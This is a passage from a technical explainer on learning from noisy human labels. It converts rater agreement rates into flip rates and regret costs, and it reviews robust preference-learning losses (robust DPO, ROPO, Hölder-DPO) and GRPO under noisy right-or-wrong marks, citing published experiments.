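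The condition can fail more easily when the flip rate depends on both the item and its true label, because the more probable noisy label can then be the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues show that if this can happen on a share s of the items, a learner with only noisy labels can have an excess error of at least s/2, however much data it collects. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, also find a lower bound proportional to the noise level. Both papers conclude that minimising errors on the noisy labels is close to the best a learner can do in the worst case without further information. The class-conditional correction described earlier does better because it also uses the two error rates.

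With more than two possible labels, it also matters which wrong labels the overseer gives. Zhu and colleagues prove that the best rule is safe for every distribution of items only if, on each item, all the wrong labels are equally likely. With ten labels, the rule is then safe even if the overseer is wrong up to 90% of the time.

### Does a large neural network meet the condition?

A large network can represent a very wide range of rules, so fitting one item well is less likely to make it worse on another. In the example, it could learn something close to C. But that flexibility also lets it memorise individual labels. Liu models a network that has memorised its training labels as giving each answer as often as that label appeared on the item. If a hard item has a single label, such a network repeats that label and is wrong about the item 45% of the time.

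To do better, the network has to pool labels from repeated or similar items. A single label is right 95% of the time on an easy item with a flip rate of 0.05, but a majority vote needs about 270 labels to be as reliable on a hard item with a flip rate of 0.45. The network may therefore get close to the best answer on common, easy items long before it does on rare, hard ones.

The regret bound has the same drawback. Suppose there are 1,000 distinct items and the comparison set contains a policy for every possible list of verdicts on them. One of these policies must be right on every item, but ln K, where K is the number of policies, is about 693. With a largest flip rate of 0.45, the bound for 100,000 rounds is about 166,500, which is more than the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing.

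In 2024 experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network trained entirely on noisy image labels fell as the noise increased. Accuracy stayed almost flat when they trained only a linear classifier on the noisy labels, using features from a network trained without them. On CIFAR-10N, a set of images labeled by human annotators, the linear classifier reached 95.7% accuracy with the noisiest labels, about 40% of which were wrong. They estimate that the most probable human label was wrong for at most about 4% of the images.

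These results suggest that good features can bring a simple classifier close to meeting the condition, at least for recognising everyday objects. They don't show this for harder judgments, where many raters may share a misconception. The experiments also used fixed data sets, whereas a network that learns online has to answer each item before seeing its label. A later section covers language-model experiments in which the errors depend on the question.

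### Measuring the rates and using them

One remedy is to label each item several times and take a majority vote. If the repeated errors are independent, this lowers both flip rates, but the rate for hard items falls slowly. The table shows the effect on A and B.

| Labels per item | Flip rate, easy | Flip rate, hard | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | B by 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.425 | B by 0.024 |
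| 5 | 0.001 | 0.407 | B by 0.007 |
| 7 | 0.0002 | 0.392 | A by 0.008 |

Seven labels per item are enough to put A ahead, but 100,000 labels then cover only about 14,300 items. Repeating labels only for the hard items takes fewer labels. With one label per easy item and five per hard item, A already leads by 0.003, because extra labels on the easy items would mostly have helped B.

The learner could instead use repeated labels to estimate each item's flip rate. However, when the rate is unknown, no fixed number of labels per item gives an unbiased loss estimate. The average of any estimate based on a fixed number of labels is a polynomial in the chance of a "bad" label. To be unbiased for a verdict of "good", that polynomial would have to equal 0 whenever the chance is below one half and 1 whenever it is above, which no polynomial does. Pooling similar items gives more data for each estimate,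 but if flip rates differ within a group, the original problem can reappear.

The learner could also get flip rates from the overseer's stated confidence. If she says she is 55% sure and is right 55% of the time, the learner can use a flip rate of 0.45. But overconfidence brings the bias back. Suppose she says she is 75% sure on hard items, where she is right only 55% of the time, and her stated confidence on easy items is accurate. The learner then divides by 0.5 instead of 0.1 on the hard items, so A's advantage there shrinks from 1 to 0.2 and the two policies tie. If she claims to be more than 75% sure on the hard items, B looks better again.

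Even when the flip rate p is known exactly, the correction divides by 1 − 2p, which is small when p is near 1/2. At a flip rate of 0.499, the corrected loss is 250.5 after a bad mark and −249.5 after a good one, so a single label can outweigh hundreds of clean ones. When the rates are known and shared by all policies, the regret bound is 2√(T ln K) times the square root of the average of 1/(1 − 2p)². In the example with easy and hard items, that square root is about 7.1, so the bound is about 9,660 for 100 policies and 100,000 rounds.

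Theorem 8 of Resler and Mansour gives a way to decide which labels to discard. Its bound is the sum of a variance term for the labels the learner keeps and the number of rounds the learner ignores. Suppose 1% of items have a flip rate of 0.499 and the rest have perfect labels. Keeping every label gives a bound of about 67,900, while discarding the noisy 1% gives about 2,350. But discarding all the hard items in the earlier example would remove every item on which A is better, and the learner would choose B.

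## What rater disagreement says about the flip rate

Measuring an overseer's flip rate directly requires items whose true labels are known. Language model developers seldom have many of these, but they often ask two people to label the same item and publish how often the labels match. If the raters' errors are random and independent, this agreement rate is enough to calculate the flip rate p. Otherwise, it can make the labels look much more or less accurate than they are.

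### From agreement to regret

Suppose each of two raters reverses the true label with probability p, independently of the other. They agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are wrong, which has probability p². Their agreement rate A is therefore

A = (1 − p)² + p² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2A − 1 = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)²

The regret factor 1/(1 − 2p) is therefore 1/√(2A − 1), and the label factor, which is its square, is 1/(2A − 1).

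| Agreement A | Flip rate p | Regret multiplied by | Labels multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.245 | 1.96 | 3.85 |
| 0.73 | 0.161 | 1.47 | 2.17 |
| 0.77 | 0.133 | 1.36 | 1.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.053 | 1.12 | 1.25 |

The disagreement rate is higher than the flip rate because an error by either rater alone causes a disagreement. At A = 0.73, the raters disagree on 27% of items, but each errs on only about 16%. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites many studies that put the noise in preference data at 20–40%. If 40% is a flip rate, the learner needs 25 times as many labels as it would without noise, but only 5 times as many if it is a disagreement rate.

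When the raters have different flip rates, p₁ and p₂, the same calculation gives 2A − 1 = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂). One agreement rate can't separate the two, but the three agreement rates among three raters can:

(1 − 2p₁)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three people compared 400 pairs of images. When two raters each chose an image, they agreed 84.9%, 81.9% or 84.6% of the time, depending on which two raters were compared. If their errors are independent, one rater has a flip rate of about 6.5% and the other two about 10%.

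The conversion also applies to preference labels, which record which of two answers a rater prefers. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies a simplified language model that learns from such comparisons, and proves that random flips multiply the bound on its lost reward by 1/(1 − 2p). Unequal error rates are less of a problem here than with good and bad marks. If a rater leans towards the first answer, showing the answers in random order gives both possible true labels the same flip rate.

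### Published agreement rates

Two early studies used human comparisons to train language models. People compared summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and answers to instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports the agreement between crowdworkers and researchers at the AI company Anthropic. *RMB* (2024) separates judgments of helpfulness from those of harmlessness. Among newer datasets, *TaP* (2025) covers general preference data, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers answers to legal questions.

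| Source | Raters or criterion | Agreement | Labels multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers | 72% | 2.27 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who produced the training data | 72.6% | 2.21 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | A separate group of labelers | 77.3% | 1.83 |
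| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowdworkers and researchers | 63% | 3.85 |
| *RMB* | Helpfulness | 70% | 2.50 |
| *RMB* | Harmlessness | 86% | 1.39 |
| *TaP* | Human annotators | Nearly 80% | 1.67 |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Double-blind check | About 80% | 1.67 |
| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | Image pairs, ties excluded | 83.8% | 1.48 |

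These rates come from different tasks, so the higher recent figures don't show that raters have improved. The 63% figure is also hard to convert to a flip rate because it compares two different groups, crowdworkers and researchers. If both groups were equally accurate, each would have a flip rate of about 0.25, and the learner would need 3.85 times as many labels. But if the researchers never erred, the crowdworkers' flip rate would be 0.37, and the learner would need about 15 times as many.

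Small samples add uncertainty. The double-blind check in *LegalRewardBench* covered 5% of its 1,331 pairs, or about 67, so a 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 70% to 90%, and the label factor could be between 1.25 and 2.5. The conversion is even more sensitive near 50% agreement. Flip rates of 0.40 and 0.45 give agreement rates of 52% and 50.5%, and measuring agreement with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 10,000 doubly labelled items.

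### Slips and near-ties

The conversion treats every disagreement as the result of a slip, such as a misreading or a wrong click. Raters can also disagree because the two answers are almost equally good, or because the raters have different values or information. And when raters make the same mistake, agreement increases.

Asking the same rater twice helps isolate slips, because her values probably don't change in a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. If each session's errors are independent slips, the flip rate is 0.2. Participants repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Near-ties would produce this pattern, but the samples are so small that the difference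 could be due to chance.

Repeated questions can also separate slips from stable differences between raters. Let W be the rate at which a rater gives the same answer when asked a question again, so that 2W − 1 = (1 − 2p)². Let V be the rate at which two raters would agree if neither ever slipped. Then 2A − 1 = (2W − 1)(2V − 1). With W = 0.82 and A = 0.73, V is about 0.86, so the raters' stable views differ on about 14% of items, while their labels differ on 27%.

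A disagreement over a near-tie costs the learner little because either answer is about as good as the other. Suppose a quarter of the pairs are exact ties, which raters decide by tossing a coin, and the flip rate on the rest is 0.1. The agreement rate is then

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.82 = 0.74

The correct regret factor is 1.25, not the 1.44 that the conversion gives, because a wrong choice on a tied pair adds no regret. Such ties are common. *ResponseRank* (2025) finds that 26% of the annotations in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, are ties.

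Agreement rates depend heavily on how researchers count ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human raters who compared research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time. But one rater often called a tie where the other chose a side, and if those cases don't count as disagreements, the raters agreed 90% of the time. Neither figure fits the conversion, which assumes two possible labels.

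Some raters may have no view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and judged that 57% involved content on which nobody would have a stable preference. If so, labels on such content carry almost no information, but the learner loses little by ignoring them.

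They also argue that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. This gap is still consistent with random flips, which move a rater's average towards the middle of the scale. If 80% of prompts are harmful, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers the share marked harmful to 68%. Their evidence on wording is harder to explain by random flips. One rater scored instructions for overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 under one wording and 0 under another. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. If a wording affects many raters in the same way, their errors are not independent.

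### Shared errors

Suppose two raters always prefer the longer answer, which is worse in 30% of pairs. They agree on every pair, so the conversion gives a flip rate of zero, yet both are wrong 30% of the time. Asking them again would not reveal the error either.

To see the general effect, let c be the covariance of the raters' errors, so that both are wrong with probability p² + c. The agreement rate then satisfies

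2A − 1 = (1 − 2p)² + 4c

If each rater errs on 25% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance c of their errors is about 0.094 and their agreement rate A is about 0.81. Converting A to a flip rate as if the errors were independent would give 0.105, less than half the true value.

This can happen even if the two raters don't have the same bias. In the previous section's example with easy and hard items, two independent raters would agree 70.5% of the time, which is close to several published rates. Converting that agreement rate would give a flip rate of 0.18 and a regret factor of 1.56, but the average flip rate is actually 0.25 and raw labels favour the worse policy.

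Real raters do share errors. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two other common biases, towards long answers and fluent but wrong ones. Because these errors are systematic, collecting more labels doesn't remove the regret they cause.

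Language models used as judges often agree with each other more than people do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict 82% of the time, against 44% for the human raters. In *TaP*, agreement among models exceeded 90%. The models may be more accurate than people, or they may have learned the same biases, and agreement rates alone can't show which.

### When raters want different things

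Raters can also disagree when none of them has made a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs on which raters preferred different answers, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. They found such disagreement in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of another dataset, HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and linked the disagreement to the length of the answers in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and to errors in the answers in 14% and 24%, respectively.

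This suggests that taste matters more than carelessness, but it doesn't measure either one. The categories describe how the answers differ, so a disagreement over a long answer and a short one could still be a rater's mistake. Repeat ratings would help separate taste from carelessness, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely have them.

Disagreement caused by vague instructions can look like a difference in values. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. But training raters does not remove every disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes disagreements that reflect different frameworks and norms.

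The regret bound can handle such differences without any correction. In each round, draw one rater at random from a fixed group. Let ℓ(r, i, t) be the loss of policy i in round t according to rater r, and let L(i, t) be the average of this loss over the whole group. The learner observes ℓ(r, i, t) for the rater it drew. Given the past, that number averages to L(i, t), so it is already an unbiased estimate. It also lies between 0 and 1, so the exponential-weights inequality gives

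Regret against the average rater ≤ 2√(T ln K)

This is the bound for perfect labels. If raters also slip with probability p, it grows by the usual factor of 1/(1 − 2p).

Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. Two raters agree 52% of the time, so the conversion gives a flip rate of 0.4 and a regret factor of 5. For 100 policies and 100,000 rounds, the regret bound is 6,786 if the majority's taste counts as the truth and 1,357 if the standard is the average rater. The learner and its labels are the same in both calculations, but a long answer adds 1 to the regret measured against the majority's taste and only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 measured against the average rater.

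The proof requires raters to be chosen at random. If people choose which items to label, a policy's observed loss may depend on who volunteers. People who label more items also have more influence. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data at one stage, so the "average rater" was mostly an average of those 20.

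A learner with low regret can also leave some raters dissatisfied. In the example, the learner converges on short answers, which 40% of raters dislike in every round. A policy that adapts its answers to the user would satisfy both groups, but the learner can choose it only if the comparison set includes it.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The average of the labels may also differ from the average benefit to users. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their preferences leads the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly harms the students who need it.

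Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but 80% of the labels are against mentioning it. If the 20% gained only 2 points, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4 points, and the labels would be the same. No algorithm given only these comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result in Theorem 3.4.

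In their terms, a user's income is "hidden context", meaning information that affects the labels but is not available to the model that learns from them. They also work out what standard preference learning does in this situation. It gives each answer a a score u(a) and assumes that a rater prefers a to b with probability σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is the Bradley–Terry model. Let P(a, b) be the share of raters who actually prefer a to b, with P(a, a) set to one half. With unlimited data on all pairs and a small penalty on large scores, the fitted scores satisfy

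Σ P(a, b) = Σ σ(u(a) − u(b)) + λu(a)

for every answer a, where the sums run over all answers b and λ is a positive constant. The right side is the same increasing function of u(a) for every answer, so answers with higher scores have higher totals on the left. Divided by the number of answers, the left side is the answer's Borda count, its average share of support against the alternatives. Standard preference learning therefore ranks answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule.

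This ranking can differ from the majority's. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but its shares add up to only 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Y's add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so Y gets the highest score. Without Z, X would win, so the result depends on which other answers are in the data.

Hidden context doesn't distort the ranking when it acts like random error. Theorem 3.2 in the same paper shows that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the deviations from that average are independent, have the same distribution for every answer, and meet a mild condition on the shape of that distribution. Raters' independent mistakes can meet these conditions, but the split over the Pell Grant does not.

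One objection to the comparison with voting, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes to Dai and Fleisig, is that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes as the data comes in. This limits how directly the theorem applies, but it doesn't help a learner recover the strength of preferences from labels that leave it out. Another objection is that average benefit is not always a better target. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

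### Treating disagreement as information

Some researchers conclude that developers should preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) argues that variation in labels often contains useful information about different values and interpretations. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can choose a single target when several are acceptable.

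Experiments support part of this case. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models, which learn to predict raters' preferences, favoured one answer almost as strongly when raters were divided as when they agreed. Predicting a range of scores for each answer made the divided cases easier to identify. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without recording which criterion applied. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model that predicted a range of scores and used the low end preferred it for 13.4%, and was only slightly less accurate on ordinary questions.

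Ghafouri and colleagues object that some of the variation doesn't reflect anyone's values. They recommend testing whether answers are stable before deciding how to combine them, and giving less weight to raters whose answers are not. In PluriHarms, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

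In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, filtering generally made reward models less accurate. Labels that raters were less confident about were less useful than others but still better than none, and excluding workers with low agreement did not help. Online learning theory predicts this for random errors, because a label with a flip rate below one half still carries some information. Another weakness of consistency tests, which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" passes them, even if the developer meant something else.

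### Majority votes or fresh items

Because agreement is imperfect, developers may want several labels for each item. At p = 0.25, a majority of three is wrong if two or three of the raters err, which has probability

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

The vote therefore lowers the flip rate from 25% to 15.6%, and the regret factor from 2 to 1.45. The table shows the effect for 100 policies and 100,000 decisions, first with as many labels as the votes require and then with a fixed budget of 100,000 labels. In the last column, the developer randomly picks which rounds to label.

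| Labels per item | Majority's error rate | Regret bound, every decision labelled | Regret bound, 100,000 labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 2,714 | 2,714 |
| 3 | 15.6% | 1,974 | 3,419 |
| 5 | 10.4% | 1,711 | 3,827 |
| 7 | 7.1% | 1,580 | 4,181 |

With three labels for every decision, the bound falls by 27%, but the developer has to buy 300,000 labels. With a fixed budget, votes of three leave two-thirds of the decisions unlabelled, and the bound rises by 26%. Labelling three new items is more useful than labelling one item three times, because the second and third labels often only repeat the first. A learner that uses votes of three needs about 1.6 times as many labels to reach the same average regret as one that uses single labels.

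In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common of three human labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per comparison so as to cover more comparisons. If every rater had the flip rate implied by 72% agreement, the vote should have raised agreement to about 78%. In the example with easy and hard items, it would have raised agreement only from 70.5% to 72.5%. The observed gain is closer to what independent errors at a steady rate would produce, although it can't rule out errors that the labelers and researchers shared.

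Repeating items is sometimes better than labeling fresh ones. When flip rates vary, extra labels on hard items can correct errors in a ranking based on single labels. A developer also needs some repeated items to measure agreement, and in the same project 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. Cost can limit how many repeats are practical. In *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI models' work with that of professionals, an expert assessment of one piece of work took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86, so three would cost about $258.

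If raters have different values, a majority vote also changes the learner's objective. Suppose one policy displeases 45% of raters on every item, while another displeases nobody on half the items and 60% of raters on the other half. The second policy displeases 30% of raters on average, so a learner that used single labels would choose it. A large panel would approve of the first policy's answers almost every time and reject the second policy's answers on half the items. A learner that used the panel's majority verdicts would therefore choose the first policy, even though it displeases more raters on average.

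## What flipped labels do in language-model training

Researchers can check how far the theory applies to language models by randomly flipping a known share of reliable labels. The theory requires each error to be independent of the past, and the error rate can depend only on whether the answer is good. Some of the experiments below meet these conditions and others break them. None of them tests the regret bound, because training a language model adjusts millions or billions of parameters rather than the weights on K fixed policies.

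### The robust loss for preference pairs

The first such experiments used preference pairs. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers in which a rater has marked one as better. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training. If the label favours answer a over answer a′, the model's agreement with the label is

g = c × [ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(a′)/π₀(a′))]

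where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model and the frozen copy give to an answer, and c is a constant that the developer sets. The loss is L = ln(1 + exp(−g)), the logistic loss from an earlier section. If the label had favoured a′, it would have been L′ = ln(1 + exp(g)).

Chowdhury and colleagues apply the general corrected loss with both error rates equal to p:

robust loss = [(1 − p)L − pL′] / (1 − 2p)

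Since L′ is L + g, this equals L − pg/(1 − 2p). The extra term makes every training step larger. Plain DPO pushes g upwards by an amount equal to the probability the model gives the opposite label, which is 0.5 when the model is undecided. The robust loss adds p/(1 − 2p) to every push, so at p = 0.4 the push becomes 2.5. A flipped label pushes just as hard in the wrong direction, but 60% of the labels are correct, so the average push is 0.6 × 2.5 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.5, the same as with clean labels.

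Label smoothing, a common alternative, uses (1 − p)L + pL′. It softens each label but doesn't correct for the flips, so it leaves a bias. Suppose 90% of raters would prefer a to a′ if nobody made mistakes, and p is 0.4. Only 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the labels then favour a. With unlimited data, plain DPO learns this 58% preference, as Liang and colleagues prove. Smoothing shrinks it again, to 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 51.6%, while the robust loss recovers the original 90%.

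All three methods still favour a, but to different degrees, with g at 0.32 for plain DPO, 0.06 with smoothing and 2.20 with the robust loss. A developer can't correct plain DPO's shrinkage of g by rescaling c, because the shrinkage varies from about fivefold for a 60% preference to nearly twelvefold for a 99% preference.

Chowdhury and colleagues bound how far the trained model's average reward falls short of the best policy's. With n pairs and d adjustable parameters, the bound is of order

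√(d/n) / (1 − 2p)

so the model needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many pairs to make up for the flips, as in online learning. However, this is a bound for a fixed set of pairs, not a regret bound. It assumes that the learner knows p, that the logarithm of each answer's probability depends linearly on the parameters (up to a normalising term), and that the starting model's answers are varied enough to reveal all of them. For a neural network, their bound on the parameter error has a further term that does not shrink as n grows.

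### Experiments with flipped preferences

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, reversed each of the 10,000 training labels with probability 0.4, and trained for 1,000 steps. They also tested the losses in the older two-stage method, which trains a reward model on the labels and then uses it for reinforcement learning. The table shows the reviews' average sentiment score, where 1 is the most positive.

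| Method | Clean labels | 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 40% flipped, label smoothing | 40% flipped, robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The label flips meet the theory's conditions because they were independent and had a single known rate. The robust loss did best with both DPO and the two-stage method. Smoothing made DPO worse but improved the two-stage method, and the bias from smoothing doesn't explain this difference on its own.

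Chowdhury and colleagues also used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogue data, whose true error rate is unknown. They tried four values of p and kept the best, 0.1. With Llama-2-7B, the robust loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, against 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for smoothing. This suggests the robust loss can be useful in practice, but it doesn't test the theory because the errors in the data may not be random.

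### Discarding suspicious labels

ROPO, the 2024 method of Liang and colleagues, tries to remove wrong labels instead of cancelling them on average. It alternates between training the model and dropping a fixed share of the pairs with the highest loss. Plain DPO makes wrong labels especially influential, because it pushes hardest on pairs where the model disagrees with the label. ROPO reduces those pushes. If u is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label, the push is

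[4k/(1 + k)²] × u × [1 + k(1 − u)]

where k is a setting of at least 1. With k = 10, the push is 0.99 when the model is undecided and 0.33 when it is certain that the label is wrong. Under plain DPO, these values would be 0.5 and 1.

Liang and colleagues report that flipping 40% of the labels lowered ROPO's win rate by at most 4% on three datasets. They flipped the labels independently, as the theory requires, but ROPO is not guaranteed to be unbiased. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, ROPO treats the correct label as suspect. Flipped labels are also hard to filter out when preferences are weak. They calculate that if raters choose the better answer 60% of the time and p is 0.3, a model trained with DPO must be within 4 percentage points of its final preferences before the loss reliably separates correct labels from flipped ones.

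Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, object that robust DPO's guarantee weakens as p grows. They want a loss under which a flipped label's influence falls to zero as the model's probability for that label approaches zero. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a pair's influence by a power of the model's probability for the observed label. With their default power of 2, a label with a probability of 5% has its influence multiplied by 0.0025.

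This relies on an assumption that the regret theory doesn't need: that a well-trained model assigns flipped labels very low probability. But if 60% of raters prefer one answer in a pair, a flipped label is not very improbable. The assumption also explains how the method could avoid a penalty that grows like 1/(1 − 2p), which the lower bound in an earlier section shows is unavoidable in the worst case.

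Fujisawa and colleagues repeated the film-review task with 40% of the labels flipped. Hölder-DPO scored 0.94, higher than every other method compared, including robust DPO, which had scored 0.99 in the earlier experiment. They then flipped 40% of the preferences in a multilingual set of conversations and trained two larger models. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the reference answer.

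| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Robust DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Robust DPO did slightly worse than plain DPO here, even though the flips were random. One possible reason is that Fujisawa and colleagues trained each model on every flipped label three times, whereas the theory assumes that each label is fresh. Chowdhury and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, which is only 1.6 passes over the data. The corrected logistic loss also has no lower bound, so training on it pushes a flexible model to become more extreme on labels it has memorised.

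Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of wrong labels, which it put at about 25% for the original Anthropic data, well above the 10% that worked best for robust DPO. Many of the pairs it flagged involved requests that a model should refuse, but both answers gave the information. Raters had no good answer to choose, so their labels were inconsistent. This inconsistency comes from the item, not from random slips, so the 25% is not an estimate of p. Removing the flagged pairs improved every method, and plain DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data.

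### Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong marks

Developers now train many models with a binary reward. The model attempts a math or programming problem, and a checker marks its answer good or bad. The checker may be an answer key, a set of tests, or another language model. Training on this bandit feedback is closer to the online setting than training on preference pairs, because the checker marks each new answer after the model gives it.

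Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's marks. It then makes answers with a positive result more probable and the rest less probable.

Flipped marks slow this process down in a way that one equation can describe. Let b be the probability that the model answers a question badly. As before, α is the rate at which the checker fails good answers and β the rate at which it passes bad ones. Good and bad answers then differ by J = 1 − α − β in their average mark. Subtracting the group average leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation s turns it into J/s. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that on average b changes at the rate

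db/dt = −η × (J/s) × b²(1 − b)²

where t counts training steps and η is proportional to the step size. The factor b(1 − b) appears twice. A group teaches the model something only if it contains both good and bad answers, and a probability close to 0 or 1 also responds weakly to each update.

Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J determines whether b rises or falls. If J is positive, bad answers disappear. If J is zero, b stays the same on average, and if J is negative, bad answers replace good ones. A model that never produces a good answer cannot learn, because the right side is zero when b = 1.

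Learning is slower when J is smaller. Rad and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a checker with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. The rule is exact for symmetric flips when half the answers are bad, so at p = 0.2 learning runs at 0.6 times the clean speed. Once b has fallen to 0.1, it runs at only 0.41 times the clean speed because of the standard deviation, s. With a perfect checker, s shrinks as bad answers become rare, and dividing by it magnifies the few differences that remain. Random flips keep s large, which weakens this magnification.

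As a result, noise slows the final phase by more than a constant factor. The equation implies that b falls like 1/t² if the checker never marks a good answer wrong, but only like 1/t if it sometimes does. At p = 0.2, reaching a 1% error rate takes roughly three times as many steps as with noiseless marks, and reaching 0.1% takes about ten times as many.

In another respect, the equation is more optimistic than the regret bound, because it tracks the average update and ignores random variation in individual labels. Under the equation, a signal factor of 0.2 slows learning about fivefold in the middle of training, whereas under the regret bound it multiplies the number of labels needed by 25.

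Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. With such a penalty, b settles above zero, where the effects of the penalty and the reward balance. A smaller J weakens the reward's effect and leaves the model closer to where it started, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning.

### Tests on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and unit tests labeled each answer correct or incorrect. The researchers then flipped each label independently at fixed rates and applied no penalty for moving away from the starting model. These flips match the theory's conditions more closely than those in any other experiment described here. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems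 on the first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs after 1,410 steps.

| J | Good answers failed (α) | Bad answers passed (β) | Problems solved | Share of the clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 16.0% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 14.6% | 23% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | 8% |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16% | Loss of 12.6 points |

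The direction of learning changed close to J = 0, as the equation predicts. The evidence that noise affects only the speed of learning is weaker. Both runs at J = 0.3 ended well below the clean run. The experiment stopped too early to show whether they would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave this question open.

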